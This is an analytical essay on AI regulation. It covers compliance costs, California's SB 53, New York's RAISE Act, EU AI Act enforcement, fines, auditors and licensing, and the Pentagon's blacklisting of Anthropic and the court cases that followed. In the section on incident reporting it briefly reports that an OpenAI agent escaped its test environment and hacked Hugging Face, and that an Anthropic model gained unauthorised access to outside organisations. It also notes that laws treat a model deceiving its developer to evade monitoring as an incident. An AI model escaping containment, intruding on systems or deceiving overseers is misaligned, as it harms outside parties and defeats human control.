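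Compliance hurts small firms more because much of its cost is fixed. If a law costs every developer $10 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would lose 0.05 per cent of that revenue, while one with $20 million would lose half. Lawmakers can avoid most of this damage by exempting small developers, as California did when it applied the strictest duties in its frontier-model law only to companies with revenue above $500 million.

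Relaxed rules can also help small firms, at least when a regulator supervises them. Giulio Cornelli and colleagues studied financial start-ups in Britain's sandbox and estimated that joining it increased the capital they raised by about 15 per cent. Investors may have valued the regulator's scrutiny as much as the relaxed rules.

There is also some evidence that regulation can delay releases. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but in the EU only in July, after the Irish privacy regulator asked for more information. The delay was short, however, and came from privacy law.

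Claims that strict AI laws drive companies away are weaker. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that technology companies warned that Colorado's first AI law would make them avoid the state, but the law never took effect, so the warning was never tested. The CCIA, a trade association, says that inconsistent state laws can raise compliance costs (Jones, 2026, *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*). This is plausible, but the CCIA's announcement does not estimate the cost. In May 2023, Sam Altman said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act. He withdrew the threat within days, and the company has since opened several European offices.

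Whether a developer can escape a law by moving depends on what the law covers. California can regulate any model sold to Californians, so a developer that moved its headquarters to Texas would still have to comply unless it gave up its customers in the most populous American state. A rule about where companies may build data centres is much easier to avoid, because they can build elsewhere. Governments are therefore more likely to compete by loosening rules on land, power and taxes than by loosening rules on model safety. In April 2026, Maine's governor vetoed what would have been the first statewide moratorium on data centres, according to LexisNexis' *Trump Administration’s Challenge to CO’s AI Law & More* (2026). Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has pitched his country as a regulation-free haven for AI, but developers based there would still have to follow European rules to serve European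 customers.

### Mistakes that are hard to undo

Supporters of restraint argue that early rules lock in mistakes. The philosopher of technology David Collingridge wrote in 1980 that a technology is easiest to control when it is new, but that by the time people understand its effects, it is hard to change. The EU's experience supports the argument. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models during negotiations. Colorado also rewrote its AI law before enforcing the first version.

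Early permissiveness can be equally hard to undo. In 1998, Congress barred states for three years from taxing internet access, then kept extending the ban and made it permanent in 2016. A three-year preemption of state AI laws could also become permanent, because companies would build products around the exemption and lobby to keep it. A country that waits may also have no suitable law when a dangerous model appears. The administration disclaimed mandatory licensing on 2 June 2026 and resorted to export controls ten days later. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute argues in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (2026) that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits. A company may prefer moderate rules it can read in advance to freedom that officials can revoke by letter.

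The risk of locking in mistakes is a good reason to avoid detailed technical requirements that will soon be out of date. It is a weaker reason to avoid requiring companies to report incidents and publish safety plans, since these give lawmakers the information they need to write better rules. Congress could set an expiry date for these duties and for any preemption it grants in exchange. If both expired together, companies that wanted to keep the preemption would have a reason to support renewing the duties.

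## Restrictive regulation: duties, audits and fines

California and the European Union require frontier developers to assess the worst risks of their models and report serious incidents. New York will do the same from 1 January 2027. None of the three requires developers to get permission before releasing a model. The state laws mainly require companies to describe their precautions and follow them. The EU's AI Act gives officials more power by letting the European Commission examine models directly and fine a large developer more than a billion euros.

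### What the laws require

California's SB 53 covers any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) calculations. Most of the duties apply only to large developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must publish a framework explaining how it tests for dangerous abilities, decides whether to release a model and protects unreleased weights. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model. The law defines catastrophic risks as those of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

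New York's RAISE Act began as a tougher bill, but lawmakers replaced much of it with text from California's law, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90 per cent, so that a first violation can cost a company up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, still requires much faster incident reports than California's law. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to administer the law, funded by the large developers.

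The AI Act has a lower computing threshold and no revenue threshold. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, with some exemptions for open models. If a model took more than 10^25 calculations to train, the Act presumes that it poses "systemic risk", which the European Commission describes as a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. Its provider must test the model, protect it from theft and reduce the risks. Most large developers have signed a voluntary code of practice on how to meet these duties, though Meta refused in 2025.

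| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Computing threshold | More than 10^26 calculations | More than 10^26 | More than 10^25 for the strictest duties |
| Revenue threshold for full duties | More than $500 million a year | More than $500 million a year | None |
| What the company publishes | Safety framework; a report with each new model | Safety framework "in detail"; a report with each new model | Summary of training data |
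| What it sends to officials | Summary of risks from internal use, normally every three months | The same, plus a statement of its owners and contacts every two years | Notice within two weeks of reaching the threshold; documents on request |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | "Without undue delay" |
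| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general; the new office for missing statements | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation; $1,000 a day for a missing statement | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Whether a company must report an event depends on how the law defines an incident, which matters as much as the deadline. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, in the summer of 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. SB 53 probably did not require either company to report these events. The law treats a loss of control as a "critical safety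 incident" only if it kills or injures someone. A model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring can also qualify, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. New York copied this definition. The EU's code of practice is broader, and directs companies to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models within five days.

### From a breach to a penalty

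The Commission has sole responsibility for enforcing the EU's rules on general-purpose models, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #11* notes. A full case would go through six steps:

1. The AI Office asks the company for documents or information. The Commission can fine a company for ignoring the request or giving a misleading answer, even if its model is safe.
2. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists refusing access to the model as another ground for a fine.
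3. The Commission can tell the company to meet its duties or reduce a risk, and in serious cases can take the model off the market.
4. Before imposing a fine, it sends the company its preliminary findings and hears the company's reply.
5. It sets the fine according to how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. It must find that the company acted intentionally or negligently.
6. The company can appeal. Under *Article 101* of the Act, the EU's Court of Justice may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

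The American route is shorter and gives officials less help. Neither state's law lets officials test a model. The attorney general has to sue the company and prove the violation, and private citizens cannot sue under New York's law. California's first official incident figures are due from January 2027. They will be anonymous and aggregated, so the public may learn how many incidents companies reported but not which companies had them.

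### The AI Office's first requests

The Commission's power to inspect models and impose fines began on 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. They were titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, found them less simple than the title suggests. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their safety duties.

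*EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies received requests. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) describes two sets of questions, one on the safety of the most advanced models and one on copyright and transparency. The second set went mainly to companies that had stayed out of voluntary talks with the office or had not published summaries of their training data. Companies that cooperated early therefore seem to have had an easier time, much as Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid recommends.

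The Commission's tone hardened after the agent incidents. On 11 September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time" for the providers to get their advanced models under control (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). In October a Commission vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring. The office had decided that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026).

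Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One difficulty is that the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so a company could argue that the Act did not yet apply to a model that broke out during testing. SB 53 is stronger here because it requires a developer's framework and regular summaries to officials to cover the developer's internal use of its models.

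Writing to more than 30 companies within a month was a quick start, but requesting information is the easiest step. The Commission's record under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, suggests that fines will take much longer. The Commission opened proceedings against Musk's social network X in December 2023 and imposed its first fine, of €120 million, two years later, a period in which frontier developers release several generations of models.

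### What a fine can deter

Suppose that a developer has a worldwide turnover of €40 billion. The most the EU could fine it, under the formula in the European Commission's *Article 101*, is

€40 billion × 3% = €1.2 billion

A state penalty of $1 million is about €0.9 million. Suppose also that the developer's new model brings in €600 million a month, or €20 million a day. The EU fine would then equal two months of the model's revenue, and the state penalty would equal about one hour of it.

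As with ignoring an informal request, a company benefits from breaking a rule when the gain exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. The table shows how likely punishment must be to deter three breaches. The gains are invented, and the last two count all the revenue from an early launch.

| Breach | Gain to the company | EU fine deters if the chance exceeds | State penalty deters if the chance exceeds |
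|---|---|---|---|
| Skipping a report | €0.5 million | 0.04% | 56% |
| Launching a week early, before safety tests finish | €140 million | 12% | Never deters |
| Launching a month early | €600 million | 50% | Never deters |

State penalties can make companies file their reports, but they are far too small to make a company postpone a launch. The limit applies to each violation, so penalties can add up, but the attorney general would have to prove more than 600 violations to match one month's revenue. The EU fine could deter a company from rushing a launch if it thought the Commission was reasonably likely to catch it.

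The example overstates the temptation to launch early, because a delay mostly postpones revenue and some of that revenue is spent on running the model. It also overstates the fine, because regulators rarely impose the maximum. The largest fine under the EU's data-protection law, €1.2 billion against Meta in 2023, was about 1 per cent of the company's turnover, although the law allowed up to 4 per cent.

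A state case could still hurt a developer in other ways, because SB 53 bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk. If a court found that a company had lied about safety, the finding would help anyone else suing it and might drive away business customers. That could easily cost the company more than $1 million.

The EU's alternative maximum fine of €15 million is harsher than 3 per cent of turnover for any company with a turnover below €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €50 million, it would amount to 30 per cent. The Act requires fines to be proportionate, so the Commission should rarely fine a small company that much.

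### Auditors

A law that punishes AI companies for breaking their own safety frameworks needs someone to check compliance, and Illinois is the first state to require this. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed in July 2026, resembles the Californian and New York laws but adds a yearly audit from January 2028. The auditor must assess the developer's compliance and internal controls (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted report and send it to the state. The penalties are the same as New York's.

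California has so far regulated AI auditors but has not required any audits. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on the subject on 9 September 2026 (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*). Under SB 813, a state agency has until January 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify as "independent verification organisations". These organisations assess the risks of AI systems, and their fees cannot depend on what they find. Senator Jerry McNerney's office calls the scheme a "voluntary flexible framework" (*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*).

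Developers do have one reason to use it, which is that an audit might help them defend against a lawsuit. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive evidence.

The other law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, nobody may sell audits of compliance with state AI law without registering. The state can remove an auditor who breaks the rules and refer the case to the attorney general. Lawmakers weakened the bill's rules on independence before passing it. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that an earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting one only during the audit, so an auditor could give a company a favourable report and start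 negotiating for a job there the next day.

OpenAI supported both laws, but the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, feared a separate Californian regime while national and international standards were still developing (Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026)). At a hearing on AB 1405, a supporter compared AI audits to the audited accounts that businesses rely on. The California Chamber of Commerce replied that there were no objective standards for judging an AI auditor's work, according to Citizen Portal.

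The Chamber was right about the standards. An accountant can compare a company's books with detailed accounting rules, but there is no agreed test for whether a model's safeguards are good enough, so the first AI audits will be better at showing whether a company kept its promises than whether those promises were adequate. Auditors are also scarce. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an early draft of SB 53 would have required audits only from 2030, to give the new auditing industry time to grow. Illinois has given the industry about 18 months.

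Who pays the auditor may matter even more than who is allowed to hire one. Esther Duflo and colleagues published an experiment in 2013 on pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally each factory chose and paid its own auditor. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories cut their emissions. Illinois and California both let the developer choose and pay its auditor. New York already charges large developers for the cost of its new office, and a state could fund auditors the same way.

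### Licensing

The strictest form of regulation short of a ban is a licence. A developer would have to convince an agency that a model was safe before releasing it, or even before training it. Sam Altman proposed such an agency for powerful models to the US Senate in May 2023, but neither Congress nor any American state has created one. New York came closest with a 2025 bill that, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*, would have banned a developer from releasing a model it judged unreasonably risky. The final law leaves out this ban. Under it, a company that looked less hard for dangers would have been freer to release its models.

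Supporters of licensing argue that a fine comes too late if a model has already helped someone to kill thousands of people. The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1984, in a related point about accidents, that the threat of paying damages is a weak deterrent when the harm could exceed everything the company owns. If a disaster would cost €2 trillion and the developer could pay at most €200 billion, it faces only a tenth of the loss and has too little reason to prevent it. Raising the maximum fine above €200 billion would not help, because the company could not pay it.

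The best-known success comes from medicine. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, repeatedly refused to approve thalidomide because the manufacturer had not shown that it was safe. The drug was sold in many other countries, where it caused severe malformations in thousands of babies.

Shavell's analysis also contains an argument against licensing, which is that rules made in advance work badly when companies understand the risks much better than officials do. Frontier AI companies have that advantage over officials. American aviation regulators let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and did not fully understand the flight-control software that contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. An AI licensing agency would probably rely on developers at least as heavily.

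Delaying approval can also do harm. Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the number of new drugs in the United States had fallen by more than half after Congress tightened the approval rules in 1962, though other economists have disputed how much of the fall the law caused. Slow licensing of AI could delay a model that helps hospitals find flaws in their software before attackers do.

Large companies may also use licensing to keep out rivals. George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation and shape it to their own advantage. OpenAI now supports "mandatory, capability-based" national safety requirements. Such rules would spare small developers with weak models, but a start-up with a strong model would find them harder to meet than OpenAI would.

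A compulsory waiting period would keep much of the benefit of a licence with fewer drawbacks. Under American merger law, companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days, and officials who want to stop the deal have to persuade a court. A similar rule for AI models above a published capability threshold would guarantee testers time to examine each one before release. An overworked agency could not block a release by failing to reach a decision. But the rule would protect the public only if testers could find a serious danger in the time allowed.

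### Thresholds that go out of date

When Newsom vetoed a broader frontier-AI bill in 2024, he objected that it set strict standards by the size of a model without properly considering whether anyone used it in risky settings. Size also becomes a worse guide to ability as training improves. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. If that continued, a model that takes 10^26 calculations to train today could be matched in two years with

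10^26 ÷ 2^3 = 1.25 × 10^25

The new model would be far below the American threshold and barely above the European one. A year later, an equally capable model would fall below both. Distillation could speed this up.

The Commission can adjust its training threshold without a new law, and can designate a model below that threshold as a systemic risk. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year but can only recommend changes to the legislature.

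The revenue threshold creates a different gap. Developers that train a frontier model but earn less than $500 million still have to report incidents under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, although the penalties in both laws apply only to large developers. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that investors valued at $32 billion in 2025, had no product on sale at the time. If such a company trained a frontier model and concealed an incident, neither state could fine it under these laws.

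### What regulators can find out

Regulators have far less money than the companies they supervise, so they will struggle to hire the people who best understand frontier models. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) put the cost of running an early version of the auditor registry at $5 million to $10 million a year. Altman claimed in 2025 that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, ten times the annual budget of the federal testing centre.

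The companies also hold most of the evidence. Under the state laws, a developer writes its own framework, runs its own tests and decides which trade secrets or security details to remove from the published version. Since it can be liable for breaking its framework, it has a reason to keep its promises vague. It can also weaken them later, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. New York's requirement to describe precautions "in detail" may reduce this vagueness, but a judge will have to decide how much detail is enough.

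Employees can correct some of this. SB 53 protects those who report a serious danger to the authorities, but only if they are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. Other employees would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. According to Mätzler, the AI Office has opened channels for whistleblowers, complaints from the public and reports from companies that build on other developers' models. These may be more useful than formal requests, because the office can ask for a document only if it has some reason to think the document exists.

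### Companies based elsewhere

New York's law, like California's, applies to developers based elsewhere. It covers any frontier model developed, deployed or operating even partly in the state. Lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up about 40 per cent of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). Few developers would give up that market or build separate models for the other 47 states, so Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard, at least until Congress overrides them.

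The EU requires most foreign providers to appoint a representative on its territory. Some companies have instead withheld products from the EU. In 2024 Meta announced that it would not release its next models for handling images and text there, blaming unpredictable regulation. It is difficult to collect a fine from a company that has no European offices, bank accounts or paying customers. A Chinese developer that publishes its model's weights could ignore the Commission, and Europeans could still download the model from servers outside the EU.

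American developers have much more to lose in Europe, but they also have the support of a powerful government. After the Commission fined X, American officials condemned the decision and barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the platform law, from entering the United States. A billion-euro fine on an American AI developer would probably provoke a stronger reaction, so the Commission may hesitate to impose one.

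## Contracts, blacklisting and compelled supply

A government can also influence AI companies as a customer. In July 2025, for example, Trump told agencies to buy only language models that meet his administration's standards of truthfulness and "ideological neutrality". A developer that doesn't sell to the government can ignore those standards.

If a supplier refuses the government's terms, officials can usually end the contract, pay for the work done and buy elsewhere. If they consider the supplier dishonest or incompetent, they can debar it from federal contracts, normally for up to three years, after giving it notice and a chance to reply. Supply-chain laws let them exclude a supplier faster on security grounds. The Defense Production Act (DPA) lets them order a company to supply the government. At a single meeting in early 2026, the Pentagon threatened Anthropic with both exclusion and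 compelled supply.

### The ultimatum to Anthropic

Anthropic was by then an established military supplier. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had given the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic offered national-security users a special version, Claude Gov, under a policy that allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision.

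In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions for a new military platform. The company gave up most of them but kept those two. It argued that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI can do with data about Americans, and that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the department to put "any lawful use" terms into all its AI contracts. The dispute came to a head within ten days:

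- On 24 February, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk or use the DPA to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.
- On 26 February, Amodei publicly refused.
- On 27 February, about an hour before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency on social media to stop using Anthropic's technology. He allowed the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.
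- On 3 March, Hegseth signed the formal designation, which Anthropic received the next day.
- On 5 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from its systems.

Talks continued after the designation. Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with Anthropic, had written the memorandum that called the company hostile. Two days later he emailed Amodei to say that they were "very close" to a deal.

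The Pentagon probably escalated because its usual threat, to stop buying, was weak. The agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's annualised revenue of about $14 billion. The company told the court that the full set of measures, by contrast, could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 alone.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement hours after the ban. It accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording that Anthropic had refused. According to the excerpts OpenAI published, its models would not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. After public criticism, it added a term prohibiting the deliberate use of its models for domestic surveillance of Americans.

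OpenAI's limit on weapons depends partly on policies that the Pentagon writes and can change, whereas Anthropic's would have applied whatever those policies said. OpenAI also said that it would run its models in the cloud, keep control of their safeguards and involve its own security-cleared staff. If so, it kept more technical control over military use than Anthropic had, even though the Pentagon was accusing Anthropic of wanting a veto over operations.

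### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth based the designation on two laws. Both require him to find in writing that excluding the supplier is necessary for national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. They differ in other ways:

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence authorisation act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
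| Who might pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage, extract data from or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| What it protects | National-security systems | Information technology that agencies use |
| Notice to the supplier | The statute does not require it in advance | Required in advance, but officials can delay it if the need is urgent |
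| Where the supplier can sue | An ordinary federal trial court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |

Because of the last difference, Anthropic had to bring two cases, and it filed both on 9 March. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, suspended the designation under the older law, along with Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 Act. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* shows that the D.C. Circuit was reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during an active military conflict, and considered the financial risk to one company relatively contained.

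### Judge Lin's ruling

On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech. The government has wide freedom to choose its suppliers, but the First Amendment limits its power to punish them for what they say. A company claiming retaliation must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win if it proves that it would have done the same without the speech.

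The Pentagon argued that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused the terms without saying so publicly. Lin disagreed. The restrictions had been in place for two years without raising a security concern, and officials first mentioned a supply-chain risk after the dispute became public. Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk had grown as Anthropic became hostile "through the press". At a hearing, the government's lawyer would not say whether officials could lawfully end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president.

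Courts usually give the government more latitude when it acts as an employer or customer, and weigh its practical needs against the speaker's rights. Lin held that this approach did not apply because Hegseth had tried to control dealings between private companies, which goes well beyond choosing a supplier. She added that the government would have lost even if the approach had applied.

Lin also found that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond before the government acted. This mattered because the Pentagon had misunderstood the technology. The memorandum warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but Anthropic could not reach a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, or see what military users typed. The government later shifted to the concern that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version, but the Pentagon tests each new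 version and decides whether to deploy it.

Finally, Lin concluded that the older statute, which concerns covert sabotage by an adversary, did not fit Anthropic, which had openly insisted on contract terms. Hegseth had also skipped required steps. His letters to Congress did not discuss less intrusive measures, and the risk assessment came from Michael, although the rules assign it to the under secretary for intelligence. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's order to contractors.

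### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under the 2018 Act by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had ample support for seeing a risk in Claude. Anthropic trains restrictions into the model, and these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would perform as needed.

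According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority read the Act's key verbs broadly, taking "manipulate" to mean skilfully operating or controlling something and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. On this reading, a supplier can be a supply-chain risk without any bad motive.

The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. The company had received prompt notice of the exclusion and a fair opportunity to contest it afterwards.

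Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the Act to stop hostile actors who use deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a security risk if it is willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. CCIA, which supported Anthropic in the case, fears that the ruling will let officials use a security law to extract better terms from suppliers.

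Judge Lin relied on Anthropic's inability to interfere with Claude once it is deployed, while the D.C. Circuit relied on Claude's training, which can make it refuse a task without anyone interfering. Both facts matter to a military customer, and an unexpected refusal could lead to deaths. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* makes a related argument for the Pentagon, that a supplier able to withhold technology or attach conditions to it creates an operational risk even if it does not intend sabotage.

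However, Lin's ruling contains little evidence of actual failures. The refusals it describes affected the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In the military dispute, an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude, but Amodei confirmed before the ban that the company did not object to it. Concern about reliability is therefore a good reason to buy another model, but a weaker reason to declare the company a security risk.

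### What the rulings leave in force

The rulings are mostly compatible in practice because they concern different orders. Under the 2018 Act, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it. Lin's ruling sets aside the designation under the older statute, the ban at the agencies that had carried out Trump's instruction, and Hegseth's order against unrelated business. MeriTalk described a similar division after the preliminary rulings in April, when defence contractors could not use Claude in Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere. Neither ruling requires the Pentagon to buy from Anthropic.

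The courts reached contradictory constitutional conclusions about largely the same events. One found retaliation and inadequate notice, and the other found neither. Lin's court is in the Ninth Circuit, so the D.C. Circuit's decision does not bind it.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to have its case reheard by the same three judges or by the full court. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. The full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

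In California, the government had appealed Lin's temporary March order, but both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was also expected to appeal the August ruling. If the two appeals courts disagree, the Supreme Court may have to decide how far officials can go in punishing a supplier.

### How blacklisting spreads

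A designation can damage a company well beyond the contracts it covers, because other customers fear being associated with the company. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic about the Pentagon's action. One partner replaced Claude with a rival's model in its non-military work for the Food and Drug Administration.

Such caution is rational even if the legal risk is small. Suppose that a contractor earns $500 million a year from the Pentagon and that Claude saves it $5 million a year in its other work. The contractor should drop Claude if using it adds more than a 1 per cent chance of losing the Pentagon's business:

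$5 million ÷ $500 million = 1%

After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. The ruling does not require this.

The full commercial damage is hard to measure. Anthropic itself forecast that it could lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar customers. The government pointed to reports that the company's revenue had grown in the spring. Lin gave those reports little weight because her temporary order was already protecting the company.

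Blacklisting also deprives the government of a tool it wants. In April, while the Pentagon was defending the designation in court, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, and the NSA was reportedly using it. Lin then treated these contacts as evidence against the government, reasoning that officials who truly feared sabotage would not have sought more of the company's technology.

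The Pentagon excluded Anthropic but did not get the terms it wanted. The exclusion may have been more effective as a warning to others. In a brief supporting Anthropic, 38 people who work in AI told the court that the measures threatened professional debate about the technology's dangers. Lin drew much of her evidence of motive from the same public attacks that made the warning so clear. If a future secretary cited only the rejected contract term and posted nothing on social media, the decision would be much harder to challenge.

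### Compelled supply under the Defense Production Act

Hegseth did not carry out his other threat, to use the DPA. The Act's main power is the priority order. An official marks a contract as necessary for national defence, and the company must fill it ahead of its other orders and pass the priority on to its own suppliers. The Act protects the company from being sued by customers whose orders it delays. The Pentagon places roughly 300,000 priority orders a year, mostly for routine military supplies. A company that wilfully disobeys can be fined up to $10,000 and its executives jailed for up to a year, and the government can also ask a court to enforce the order.

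A second power, allocation, lets the president direct how companies distribute scarce materials, services and facilities. In April 2020 the government used it to keep masks and gloves in the country during the pandemic. The government could in principle also use it to reserve AI chips or data-centre capacity for military work. But to control the general civilian market, the president must first find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet defence needs without serious disruption.

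The Act also lets the government collect information from industry. Biden used this power in October 2023 to require developers of the largest models to report their training plans, safety test results and measures for protecting model weights. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but Trump rescinded Biden's order before the department finalized the rule.

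Whether the Act could have forced Anthropic to remove its restrictions depends on what exactly the Pentagon demanded:

| Demand | Strength of the government's case |
|---|---|
| Supply the existing model before serving other customers | Strong, because this is what priority orders do |
| Supply the existing model without the two contractual restrictions | Disputed |
| Train a new model that refuses fewer military tasks | Weak |

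The second demand would have needed no technical work, because the two restrictions were purely contractual. The government could argue that a company must not give a priority order worse terms than a comparable ordinary one. Anthropic could reply that the rules let a company reject an order if the buyer won't accept the company's regular terms of sale, and that its usage policy was one of those terms. No court has decided whether the regular terms include limits on what a customer may do with an AI model.

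Anthropic could answer the third demand with a rule that lets companies reject orders for products they do not supply. Lin's findings would help, since she accepted that developers cannot update Claude like ordinary software and must train a new model to replace the old one. The government might cite Trump's March 2020 order that General Motors make ventilators, which it had never sold. But General Motors was already preparing to make them with a medical company and did not challenge the order, so no court tested the rule.

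A company could also argue that forcing it to retrain a model violates the First Amendment. Apple made a similar argument in 2016, when the FBI obtained a court order requiring it to write software to help unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. The FBI found another way into the phone and dropped the case before an appeals court could rule. Even if the government won a retraining case, it would depend on unwilling engineers to do difficult work well, and it might struggle to prove that they had done it badly.

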